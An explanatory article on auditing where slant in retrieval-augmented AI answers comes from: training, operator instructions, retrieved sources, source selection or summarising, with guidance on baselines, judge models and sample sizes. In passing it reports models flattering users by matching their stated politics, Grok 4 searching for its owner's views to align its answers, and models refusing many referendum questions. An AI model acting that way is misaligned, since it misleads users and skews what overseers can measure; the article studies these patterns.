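# How to tell whether an AI model's slant comes from its training or from the sources it retrieves

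## Where slant can enter an answer built from retrieved documents

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, one fragment at a time. Chatbots and AI search engines run on these models. Many of these products first fetch documents from the web or a private archive and add them to the model's input, and the model then writes a reply from them. Engineers call the fetching retrieval and the whole process retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

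A model's answers may have a slant, meaning they lean systematically toward one side, group or view relative to a stated reference point. People who notice a slant usually suspect that the company trained the model badly or that the model read biased articles. Both can be true, and both suspicions need to be more precise before they can be tested.

In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) asked language models almost the same question as "How does raising the minimum wage affect workers and businesses?" They gave the models two answers to choose from: a higher minimum wage improves the living standards of low-paid workers, or it eliminates jobs and hurts small businesses. A search assistant that writes its own answer might instead reply that a higher minimum wage gives some workers a raise but causes others to lose their jobs, and that small firms carry most of the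 burden. This section calls that invented reply the job-loss answer.

### Why a slanted answer need not be false

An answer can be slanted even when it reports its source accurately, if it leaves out relevant findings. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) gives sample search queries about a proposed US minimum wage of $10.10 an hour. Two of them cite the same Congressional Budget Office report, but one mentions the nearly one million people the raise would lift out of poverty, and the other mentions the roughly 500,000 jobs it would eliminate. An answer that included only one of these figures would be slanted in this way.

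In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) study this pattern as informational bias, where a writer includes, omits or stresses facts in ways that shape how readers understand an event. A fact they label "biased" may be true or false. Their five annotators had to guess which facts would sway a reader, and they agreed only moderately.

Checking whether each sentence is true, or whether the retrieved documents support it, will not find the slant. If all three retrieved articles dwell on job losses, a faithful summary will too, and it will pass both checks. An error also does not necessarily create slant, since an answer can get a date wrong without favouring anyone.

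### The path of the question through the system

Slant can first enter during pretraining, the first and longest training stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The result is called the base model. If most sentences about minimum wages in that collection go on to mention layoffs, the base model learns to treat layoffs as the likely continuation. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that models from different companies rank news outlets in much the same order whenever their preferences are strong. They suggest shared web data as the reason, but this is still a conjecture. When they counted how often outlets' names appear alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining collections, the counts did not explain the rankings.

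Post-training is the training that turns the base model into an assistant, including fine-tuning on example replies and on people's preferences between replies. Raters may reward one economic view without meaning to. They also tend to reward agreement, and *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) traces models' habit of agreeing with their users to this. A user who mentions owning a café might therefore get the job-loss answer when a cashier would not. Two of the models Khan and colleagues studied share the base model Llama-3.1-8B, but one went through ordinary instruction tuning and the other was trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their preferences among sources differed markedly.

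The operator, the company that builds the product and chooses its instructions and sources, can also introduce slant. (The developer trains the model; one company may do both.) The instructions go in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's question and which takes precedence over it. According to *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025), the developer writes one layer of these instructions, the operator adds another, and the user sees neither. In the paper's tests of six commercial models, moving the same demographic information from the user's message into the system prompt changed how the models described groups of people and ranked them for resources. A single line asking the assistant to keep small employers in mind could lead a model with no slant of its own to give the job-loss answer.

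Such edits take effect quickly. In July 2025 xAI told its chatbot Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", Fortune (2025) reported. Asked on July 8 how many genders there are, Grok answered "potentially infinite". By July 11, after another rewrite of its instructions, it dismissed that idea and answered two, according to The Decoder, a technology news site summarizing a New York Times investigation.

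Next the system needs a search query, which may be the user's own words or written by the model. The query's wording can slant the results even when the collection being searched is balanced. Tang and colleagues built a collection with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles on each news story, and searched it with left- and right-worded queries about the same story. All six search methods they tested returned articles that leaned toward the query's side. Their queries came from human users or imitated them, but a query that a model writes goes through the same search process.

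Slant can enter through the model's search query, as it did with Grok 4. xAI admitted, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that when users asked the model for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or its owner Elon Musk might have said, to align itself with the company. The official instructions would not have revealed this. As The Decoder pointed out, the system prompt did not mention Musk's opinions and asked for sources representing all parties. xAI nevertheless responded by editing the prompts, so a company may not repair a slant where it arose.

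The system searches a corpus, the collection of documents it can choose from, such as the indexed web or the archive of a business newspaper. If the newspaper's archive holds forty articles on shop closures and five on household income, even a fair search will return mostly articles on closures. Kim and colleagues varied the mix of liberal and conservative documents in a small corpus and found that the slant of the answers tracked the mix.

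The retriever ranks the documents and decides which ones reach the model. The documents it delivers for one question are called the retrieved set. Many retrievers convert the query and every document into long lists of numbers and pick the documents whose numbers lie closest to those of the query. The retriever learned from data which texts to place close together. If it places "affect businesses" nearer to trade-press articles than to studies of family budgets, the retrieved set will tilt the answer toward job losses. Kim and colleagues scored the documents that an ordinary retriever delivered for political questions on a scale from -1 (all liberal) to 1 (all conservative) and got -0.43, though that figure includes any lean already in the corpus.

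In many current products, the model also acts as an agent, deciding which search results to open or cite. Khan and colleagues gave models three articles on the same event, one each from a left, a centre and a right outlet. Most models favoured the left and centre outlets, more strongly when outlet names were visible. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) found that in shopping-style searches, an item from a preferred source beat one from a dispreferred source about two-thirds of the time, even when it met one requirement fewer. The political direction varies between systems. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three web-connected models for news on 24 topics. Compared with Google News, GPT-4o-Mini gave more space to right-leaning outlets, while Gemini-2.0-Flash tilted modestly left. An audit like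 this records only the outlets in the final output, so it cannot show whether the slant came from the search query, the ranking of results or the model's choice among them.

A model can open a document and still leave its contents out of the answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had models search small fictional worlds in which some documents supported a wrong name and others the right one. When a document with the wrong name headed the results, MiniMax M2.5 adopted that name in 66% of the 181 runs in which it had opened a document supporting the right one. Claude Opus 5 never did so in 58 such runs, but it adopted the wrong name in 43% of the runs in which it had not opened a document supporting the right one. Similarly, a model could open the study of family incomes and then base its whole answer on the article about closures.

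Slant can also enter at the last step, when the model condenses many facts into a paragraph. Lai and colleagues gave models one left, one centre and one right article per question, each sufficient to answer it alone. Across eight models, the answers reproduced on average between 41% and 66% of the slanting facts particular to a given side. The side that came through most strongly changed from one generation of models to the next, and the gaps between sides in their main test were too small to establish for any single model. Tone can also introduce slant. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes models that attach caveats to one side's claims or scrutinise them harder. Each caveat is defensible, and the pattern appears only across many answers.

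Any of these steps could have produced the job-loss answer, word for word. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the user included a wrong guess with the question and asked the model to check it. Accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, by 34 for Qwen3-Next and by 21 for GLM-5. For Luna, the share of runs in which the search found any evidence against the guess fell by 55.5 points. Qwen3-Next still found such evidence in most runs but opened it far less often. GLM-5 found and opened it about as often as before, but still gave wrong answers more often. A reader who saw only the answers could not have told these three failures apart. They were factual errors about invented people, not political slants, but political questions go through the same steps.

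### What it means for a slant to "come from" something

A testable definition is that a slant comes from a component to the extent that changing that component alone would change the slant. This definition is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what would have happened otherwise, and it follows a long tradition in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) starts from David Lewis's idea that a cause makes a difference from what would have happened without it.

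"Without it" leaves open what would have happened instead. In the encyclopedia's example, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The theft made her ill compared with leaving the shop empty-handed, but not compared with paying for the same cake. Several philosophers conclude that a causal claim always has the form "this rather than that".

Whether retrieved documents add slant to an answer depends on the baseline. Kim and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored -0.85 on political questions with no documents and -0.50 with them, where lower scores are more liberal. Retrieval therefore made the answers less liberal than they were with no documents. But the retrieved documents leaned liberal, and the answers shifted in a conservative direction when the researchers switched to retrievers that returned more conservative documents. Compared with a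 balanced set, the original documents would probably count as a source of liberal slant. A claim that "the slant comes from the documents" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the baseline.

Choosing a replacement is harder for training. A model can't write sentences without pretraining, so the comparison has to be with another model. Two models from different companies differ in almost everything, so a base model and its post-trained version make a cleaner pair.

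The test can also miss a component's effect when another component would produce the same answer. The encyclopedia gives the example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so the bottle breaks with or without Suzy's throw. Similarly, suppose that a model would give the job-loss answer from training alone and that its documents all contain the same answer. Removing the documents changes nothing. Swapping in a model without the slant may also change nothing, since it would summarise the documents. An auditor who changed one component at a time could conclude that neither was responsible, so some tests have to change two together.

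An answer's slant can't always be divided into percentages, such as 60% from training and 40% from sources. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) explained when such a division makes sense. If two men each lay bricks, we can count the bricks to find each man's share of the wall. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Retrieval systems can resemble the second case. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the answers changed linearly with the mix of the corpus when the retriever was ordinary, but not when the researchers had biased it heavily to one side. The effect of the corpus therefore depends on the retriever, and neither has a fixed share.

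### Three meanings of "the model's own slant"

The model takes part in several of these steps, so "the model's own slant" can mean at least three things. Closed-book slant is the slant of its answers when the system retrieves nothing. Slant under balanced sources is the slant that remains when the model reads a balanced or neutral set of documents. Selection slant is the slant the model adds through the queries it writes and the sources it opens, trusts or cites.

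In an invented example, an auditor asks a news assistant 100 differently worded questions about the minimum wage and sorts the answers by whether they stress benefits to workers, costs to business, or neither. The slant score is the share stressing costs minus the share stressing benefits, so it runs from -1 to 1. The auditor then gives the assistant a pool of articles split evenly between the two sides and uses the same method to score the 200 articles the assistant opens.

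| What the auditor scores | Stress benefits | Stress costs | Neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no documents | 70 | 10 | 20 | -0.60 |
| Answers from a fixed, balanced set | 25 | 20 | 55 | -0.05 |
| Articles opened from the even pool | 70 | 130 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Answers in normal use | 20 | 40 | 40 | +0.20 |

In this example, the model's answers favour the raise when it has no documents and are close to even when it is given documents from both sides. When it searches for its own sources, it tends to choose the financial press, which here writes mostly about costs, so its users read answers that lean against the raise. Someone who tested the model without documents would report the opposite slant from the one those users see.

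The measured effect of the documents depends on the baseline. Normal retrieval moves the answers by 0.80 compared with no documents, but by only 0.25 compared with the balanced set. That 0.25 is inherited slant, the part that changes when the documents change and the model stays fixed. But the model may have picked many of those documents itself, so it may still have contributed to the inherited slant. To test this, the auditor would have to let another model choose the articles and give them to the first one to read.

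## Measuring the slant before dividing it

The four scores in the minimum-wage example depend on choices the auditor made before asking anything: which two sides to compare, what counts as zero, what to ask and who labels the answers. These choices can change a score a lot, and they have to stay the same through every later test. An auditor who changes the labeler halfway through may mistake the resulting shift in scores for an effect of the documents.

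### The axis and the zero point

The axis is the pair of sides that the score compares. Political audits mostly use left against right, which can hide strong slants on particular topics. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme* compares 31 models with legislators, judges and a sample of US voters. It finds that the models' overall lean is small because their extreme views on particular topics offset each other. Auditors should therefore score each topic separately before averaging, and they may need more than one axis. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) uses nine dimensions of ideology to compare Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. Grokipedia particularly favoured politicians of the economic right, while Wikipedia favoured socially liberal ones. A single left-right score would have combined these economic and social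 slants.

A measure of slant also needs a definition of zero. If the standard is equal treatment, a model scores zero when it handles both sides alike. According to Harvey's article *Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic trains its model Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test". Passing such a test generally means describing a view so well that people who hold it accept the description. It is hard to decide which questions have two sides that deserve equal treatment. Few people, for example, would want it for the question of whether vaccines work.

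Auditors can also measure slant against public opinion. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, took questions from surveys of Americans and checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. They measured closeness by Wasserstein distance, which is how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one set of answers into the other. If a model always picks "agree" and Democrats split evenly between "agree" and the neighbouring "neutral", half the probability has to move one step, so the distance is half a step. The zero point shifts whenever the parties' views do, and the survey answers date from 2017 to 2021.

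Expert judgement is less tied to the latest poll. Vlahos and colleagues took politicians' positions from V-Party, a dataset in which experts rate political parties. They avoided ratings by language models because the models under study would then have helped define the categories they were judged by.

Finally, researchers can ask readers to judge the slant. In 2025 Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, asked Americans to compare anonymous answers from 24 models head to head on 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) records 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this lean, though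 Republicans thought it stronger. OpenAI's models had the greatest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second greatest. One answer that readers saw as left-leaning, from an Alibaba model, argued for abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence.

When readers from different parties agree, they are less likely to be reporting only their own politics, but they can still be mistaken. Hall told Harrison that an answer people find neutral may be factually wrong.

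The choice of zero matters more for judging an answer's slant than for measuring how much retrieval changed it. In the earlier example, retrieval moved the score by 0.80, from -0.60 to +0.20, and a new zero that shifted every score equally would not change that difference. By the old zero, retrieval reversed the slant. If the auditor decided that +0.20 was the fair position, retrieval would instead have removed the slant.

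### Scoring five answers

The slant score is S = (R - L) / n, where R is the number of answers that lean right, L is the number that lean left, and n is the total number scored. The table applies this formula to five invented answers, each scored -1 for left, +1 for right or 0 for neither.

| Question | Answer, in brief | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Should the minimum wage rise? | It would cost jobs, and small firms would carry most of the burden | +1 |
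| Should cities cap rents? | Caps keep families in their homes (nothing on housing supply) | -1 |
| Should parents get school vouchers? | Two arguments for, two against, no verdict | 0 |
| Should fuel taxes rise? | They cut pollution, and the state can compensate poorer drivers | -1 |
| Should immigration fall? | The model declines to answer | none |

The four usable answers give a score of (1 - 2) / 4 = -0.25. If the auditor counts the refusal as a 0, the score becomes -0.20. If the model had answered, the score could have been anything from -0.40 to 0.

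Refusals are especially likely to mislead an auditor who is testing the effect of documents. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked models to vote on Swiss referendum proposals in German. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time when given only a short summary, but 13% of the time when given the full official text. Grok 4.20 refused more often with longer texts. If documents change which questions a model answers, the average can change even if no individual answer does. The auditor should compare only the questions that the model answered under both conditions, and report refusals separately.

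Very different models can also have the same score near zero. In 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models and sorted the answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that Grok gave only the left side in 40% of its answers, only the right side in 33% and both in 27%. Gemini's shares were 7%, 0% and 93%. Both models score -0.07, although Gemini nearly always presented both sides and Grok usually presented only one, because Grok's left-only and right-only answers almost cancelled out. An auditor should therefore publish all three shares beside the score.

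### What the Washington Post measured

The other models in the Post's test leaned left more clearly. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%. Even Arya, which the social media platform Gab markets as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

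Much of the gap between models may reflect how they handled the Post's instructions, which limited them to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. A critic who reran the test with those instructions got results for GPT-5.5 close to the Post's. Without the word limit, the share of left-only answers fell to 62%, and with none of the instructions it fell to 34%. It fell to about 16% when the critic then dropped questions where the answer attributed to one side has little support among that side's voters, such as whether the US should conquer territory for its resources.

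But an answer can present both sides and still favour one. When the critic scored the remaining answers more strictly, nearly 73% of them showed at least some preference for the left. The same answers can therefore make a model look mostly balanced or mostly left-leaning, depending on whether the scorer checks if they mention both sides or which side they favour. The Decoder also objected that right-leaning positions on some of the Post's topics conflict with the scientific consensus, so a balanced answer on those topics would be less accurate.

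It is unclear whether the models could search the web during the Post's test. Mediaite quotes the Post as testing "the AI models behind" the chatbots, which suggests that its reporters called the models directly, but search may still have been on. If it was off, the scores measure the models' slant when answering without sources, not the slant of the sources that users get. If it was on, the scores combine the models' own slant with the slant of the documents they retrieved, and separating the two would require saved copies of those documents.

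OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors on a test of about 500 prompts. The test excludes web search because search involves separate systems for retrieving and selecting sources, so the improvement may not carry over to answers built from search results. OpenAI's 0-to-1 scale also measures the amount of bias but not its direction, so it could not show whether a set of documents pushes answers left or right.

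### Questionnaires and referendums

Barmettler's study compared two kinds of question. The first came from Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that helps voters find candidates who share their views. It asks about policy proposals, including a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler gave it to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The models came out left of centre. He then asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 proposals from federal referendums held between 2021 and 2026. He left Gemini out of the main results because of its refusals.

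On the referendums, the remaining eight models agreed most with centrist parties. The correlation between how far right a party stands and how much a model agrees with it averaged -0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted, though with eight models only a strong relationship would have shown up.

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models accept progressive principles but reject concrete proposals once these come with trade-offs. Left-wing parties propose more changes, so a model that rejects most changes will look less left-wing. Grok, for example, voted no on 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and on 94% of those where yes was the conservative one. However, the questionnaire and the referendums also covered different issues, and the questionnaire offered four answers while the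 referendums offered two, so the design can't isolate the effect of concreteness. Whatever the cause, an auditor can't assume that a questionnaire score will hold for the questions that users ask.

Grok's voting also illustrates a simpler problem. If yes is the left-wing answer to most questions, a model that answers no to everything will look right-wing. Törnberg and Schimmel found a similar imbalance in the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that many audits use. It has 36 statements that lean right and 20 that lean left, so a model that tends to choose "agree" would score further right. Making yes the left-wing answer to half the questions and the right-wing answer to the other half removes this problem.

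### Who seems to be asking

Models tend to agree with their users, which can also distort an audit. Törnberg and Schimmel collected 30,990 responses from six models and varied only what the asker said about themselves. When the asker gave no introduction, all six models leaned left on three questionnaires. On the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, their answers were closer to the Democrats' 70% to 77% of the time. This fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker first identified as a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85% and 93% when the asker identified as a progressive Democrat.

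Törnberg and Schimmel think models treat a bare questionnaire as the work of an academic who expects liberal answers. The models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their replies when asked to describe who was likely asking. They chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time when asked which answer that person wanted to hear. This is suggestive, but a model's account of itself may not match what drives its answers.

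The lopsided shift has other possible explanations. A model that starts near the left end of the scale has more room to move right than left. It may also read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to write like one, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably plays some part. When they introduced the asker as a retiree or an ordinary American instead, answers moved right less than a tenth as far as they did for the conservative Republican. The left lean therefore seems to come from more than the model adjusting its answers to suit researchers, though the test used only 30 questions.

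ChatGPT users rarely state their party, but the product may have stored what they said in earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit by a Princeton group in which 160 Americans asked ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts. With memory on, the answers moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. ChatGPT almost never endorsed a candidate outright, and the difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

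That effect is far smaller than that of stating a party, but it would still skew an audit run from a staff member's personal account, so the auditor should use a fresh account with memory off. If most of the product's users share one political outlook, a second run with a stated identity will show how much the result depends on that identity.

### Repeats, wordings and order

Chatbots seldom give exactly the same answer twice, even when nothing has changed. The Princeton group dealt with this by asking every question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. They measured the average gap in slant between answers from different settings, then subtracted the average gap between answers from the same setting. Without the subtraction, random variation would have looked like an effect of memory, because the size of a gap is never negative. The same method works for documents or any other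 component.

Repeats matter less for multiple-choice questions. When Törnberg and Schimmel ran their main questions four times, most gave the same letter each time.

However, repeating one wording doesn't show how the model would respond to another. The evidence on how much wording matters is mixed. Barmettler cites Röttger and colleagues, who found that Political Compass results swing with the prompt. He also cites Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, who traced more than 90% of the variation in scores to the choice of model and less than 2% to phrasing in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Both findings could be true if a new wording moves most models in the same direction. An auditor could then rely more on a comparison between two versions of one system than on either version's absolute score. It is still worth writing several wordings of each question, some friendly to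 each side. OpenAI wrote five per topic, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative, and found that the charged liberal ones pulled its models furthest from objectivity.

The order in which a prompt names the two sides can even reverse a result. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* discusses an early study that asked ChatGPT for the positions of the average Democrat and the average Republican and compared them with its own. Colin Fraser pointed out that when the two parties swapped places in the prompt, ChatGPT agreed with Republicans most of the time. The study also put all its questions in one prompt, and ChatGPT seemed to lose track of the task partway through. Auditors can avoid both problems by rotating the order of the sides and starting a new conversation for each question.

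### When a model does the scoring

People are slow to rate hundreds of answers, so most auditors use a language model as the judge. On ordinary material, judge models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. For *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and three models rated the political stance of 200 texts. The typical human and model ratings correlated at 0.85, but for about a fifth of the texts, they fell on different sides of neutral or only one was neutral. Agreement is lower on harder material. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the correlation was 0.63 on 100 answers from the condition where the judge models agreed least with each other.

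Judges can also err in one direction. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. The models recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that all the models in its stance test softened strong political judgements toward neutral. Judges also differ in strictness. In the encyclopedia study, DeepSeek called 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%. Even so, all four judges rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, which again suggests that judges' comparisons are more reliable than their absolute ratings.

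An auditor can correct for a judge's errors if people label a sample of the answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out the method. Suppose a judge correctly flags 90% of left-leaning answers, wrongly flags 30% of the others, and flags half of all answers. If t is the true share of left-leaning answers, then 0.9t + 0.3(1 - t) = 0.5, so t is one third, and the judge's figure is 1.5 times the true share. For a score with three labels, the auditor needs to know how often the judge confuses each label with each of the others.

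The same errors make changes look smaller. If new documents raise the true share of left-leaning answers by 10 percentage points, the share measured with this judge will rise by only 6. This assumes the judge's error rates stay the same after the change, which may be wrong. Answers written from documents tend to include citations and quotations, which might lead a judge to rate them as more neutral. People should therefore label a sample from each condition. Human labels matter even more if the auditor defines zero slant by how readers perceive the answers. Hall told Harrison in 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately.

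### How many questions to ask

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether changing the documents moves the slant score by 0.10. For each question, the auditor subtracts the score under the old documents from the score under the new ones. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, the number of questions needed is about

n = (2.8 × 0.6 / 0.10)² ≈ 282.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. Detecting a change of 0.05 would take four times as many questions. With 30 questions, the smallest change the auditor could reliably detect is about 0.31.

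If the judge shrinks every change to 60% of its true size, as in the example above, a real change of 0.10 will look like 0.06. With the same standard deviation, the auditor would then need 784 questions.

Asking each question several times reduces only the random variation between answers. Suppose that in the original calculation the variance of 0.36 consists of 0.20 from random variation and 0.16 from real differences in how questions respond to the documents. Four answers per question under each condition would cut the 0.20 to 0.05, and about 165 questions would be enough. But this would take 1,320 answers, compared with 564 for 282 questions asked once under each condition. Adding new questions is therefore more efficient than repeating old ones, unless good questions are scarce.

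The new questions also have to cover different topics. The 100 wordings in the earlier example were all about the minimum wage, so they could support a conclusion about the minimum wage but not about economic policy in general.

### What to freeze

Before changing any component, the auditor should write down the questions with all their wordings, the axis and its zero point, the labelling rules, the judge's exact version and instructions, how to treat refusals, the number of repeats and the smallest change that would matter. These should then stay the same. Base models need a different question format because they don't follow instructions.

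The auditor should record the model version, system prompt, sampling settings, language, location and whether memory is on. The system prompt matters especially because Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that a simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant readers saw. The auditor should also explicitly turn search on or off. If it is on, the auditor should save every query and document, because the same search may return different pages next week.

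Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. To catch this, the auditor can rerun part of the original test unchanged at the end. If the scores differ from the first run, the model or something else has changed, and the auditor can't attribute the differences between conditions to the component under test.

It is also best to collect all the answers before scoring any. The judge can then rate them in one batch, in random order and without knowing which condition each came from, as the Princeton group's judges did. If citations would reveal the condition, the auditor should remove them before scoring and keep the original answers.

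## Turning retrieval off and reading the difference

Once the measurement is fixed, the auditor can start changing the system, and retrieval is the easiest part to remove. In this test, called an ablation, the auditor asks the same model the same questions with and without documents and compares the two slant scores. The result is easy to misread, because the difference between the scores does not measure the slant of the documents.

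### Three sets of answers

The auditor asks the same questions in three runs, keeping the model and instructions the same. The first run has retrieval on, and the auditor saves every document the system fetches. The second has retrieval off. In the third, the auditor replaces each saved document with an irrelevant one of the same length, in the same place in the prompt.

The news assistant in the minimum-wage example scored -0.60 without documents and +0.20 in normal use. Suppose it scores -0.40 when it reads hockey reports instead of articles about wages. Then reading documents of any kind moved the score by 0.20, and the content of the fetched articles moved it by a further 0.60. An auditor who skipped the hockey test would attribute the full 0.80 to the content of the articles.

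Hockey reports could change an answer about wages by making the prompt longer or by leading the model to write in the cautious style of someone summarising sources. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) gives an extreme case of irrelevant text changing answers. It presented models with moral choices and added either a relevant statement, such as a survey result favouring one group, or an irrelevant statement of the same form. In the survey version, when Llama 3.3 70B answered without reasoning first, its choices shifted more in response to the irrelevant statement than to the relevant one. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) argues that researchers studying changes inside a model need a control prompt of equal length to separate the effect of the added content from the effect of the added length.

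Using irrelevant documents instead of none also lets the auditor keep the instructions identical. A prompt with documents usually tells the model to use them, which makes no sense when there are none. In their political test, Kim and colleagues asked models to "choose the best answer" without documents and to choose it "based on the CONTEXT" with them, so the instructions changed along with the documents.

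The choice of irrelevant text matters. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares five kinds: random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense, random Wikipedia paragraphs, and passages that belong to other questions in the same dataset. Passages from other questions are probably best for an audit because they look most like what the system normally fetches, but the auditor has to trim them to length. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) gives its documents exactly the same number of tokens, the fragments in which a model reads text. When asked for the capital of France and given an irrelevant document stating the capital of Canada, the model answered "Paris" from memory.

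The placement of documents in the prompt also affects a model's accuracy. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) added random documents to prompts that already contained a document with the answer. This raised Llama 2's accuracy in one arrangement of the documents and lowered it in two others.

The irrelevant text also has to be politically neutral. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues had models read long political works and then answer survey questions. When they masked the 200 sentences most closely related to each question, Grok 4 still changed its position in 90% of the tests that used conservative works. The works were up to 80,000 words long, so plenty of relevant material may have remained. Still, a partisan essay about abortion would be a poor control for a question about wages.

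Models may also respond to irrelevant documents by saying that their sources don't cover the question. These replies count as refusals.

### When the switch changes more than search

An operator that built its own system can usually leave out the retrieved documents. Outsiders testing a commercial product have less control, because the product's search setting may change several things at once.

In many products, turning search on allows the model to search but doesn't require it to. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked four models to estimate figures on topics such as health and personality. It allowed up to five web searches per question and let the models decide when to search. With search available, Claude Sonnet's median error rose by 140% and Gemini Pro's by 77%. These figures measure the effect of offering search, because they include any questions where the model didn't use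 it.

The auditor should therefore record which questions triggered a search. Suppose the model searches for 40 of 100 questions, and offering search moves the average slant score by 0.08. If offering search has no effect on the other 60 questions, the average move on the 40 is 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20. The auditor should compare those 40 answers with answers to the same questions when search is off, rather than with the 60 unsearched answers, because the model may search mostly on recent or divisive topics.

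Retrieval can't always be turned off. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) could disable search in ChatGPT and Claude but not in Gemini, so they began each Gemini prompt with a request not to search. A model can still search despite such a request, and adding the request changes the prompt.

Comparing the chat product with search to the model's programming interface, or API, without it doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the two also differ in other ways. Developers use the API to send requests to a model from their own software, and it leaves out the hidden instructions that the chat product adds. With search off in both, Wang and colleagues sent identical questions to the two versions of seven systems within seconds of each other, and scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On a test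 of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API, by 92.8% to 91.5%, but lost in the chat product, by 90.8% to 93.9%.

The missing instructions don't seem to explain it either. When the researchers added publicly circulating versions of the chat products' hidden instructions to their API requests, the average gap in accuracy fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. This gap is larger than 3.4 because it ignores the direction of each difference, so differences can't cancel out. The copied instructions may have been out of date, and the companies may run slightly different models in their chat products and APIs.

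The gap between a chat product and the API can be much larger for behaviour than for accuracy. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat product as through the API. If an auditor compared a searching chatbot with an API model, such differences would look like effects of retrieval.

A partial solution is to save the documents that the product fetched and give them to the model through the API. The auditor can then remove or replace documents without changing anything else. Before doing so, the auditor should check that the API model, given the saved documents, produces about the same slant as the product did. If it doesn't, the results apply only to the API model.

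### Kim and colleagues' 240 systems

Kim and colleagues compared models with retrieval on and off, then changed which documents the models read while keeping the models fixed. They used three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model), two sizes of Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion) and Mistral 7B.

They tested two kinds of slant. Each of the 145 gender questions asks for the name of one person, such as a famous athlete who has broken several records, and either a man or a woman could be a correct answer. Each of the 200 political questions, such as the minimum-wage question, offers a liberal and a conservative answer. Gender scores run from -1 (all men) to 1 (all women), and the political scale is the same as before.

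To vary the documents, the researchers retrained a small retriever to favour documents about women or documents with conservative views. They varied how long they trained it and how much of it they altered, which produced 60 retrievers for each of the two sets of questions. From each set of 60, they chose 20 spread evenly across the range of slants and connected each one to all six models, making 240 systems. Every system gave the model only the top-ranked document.

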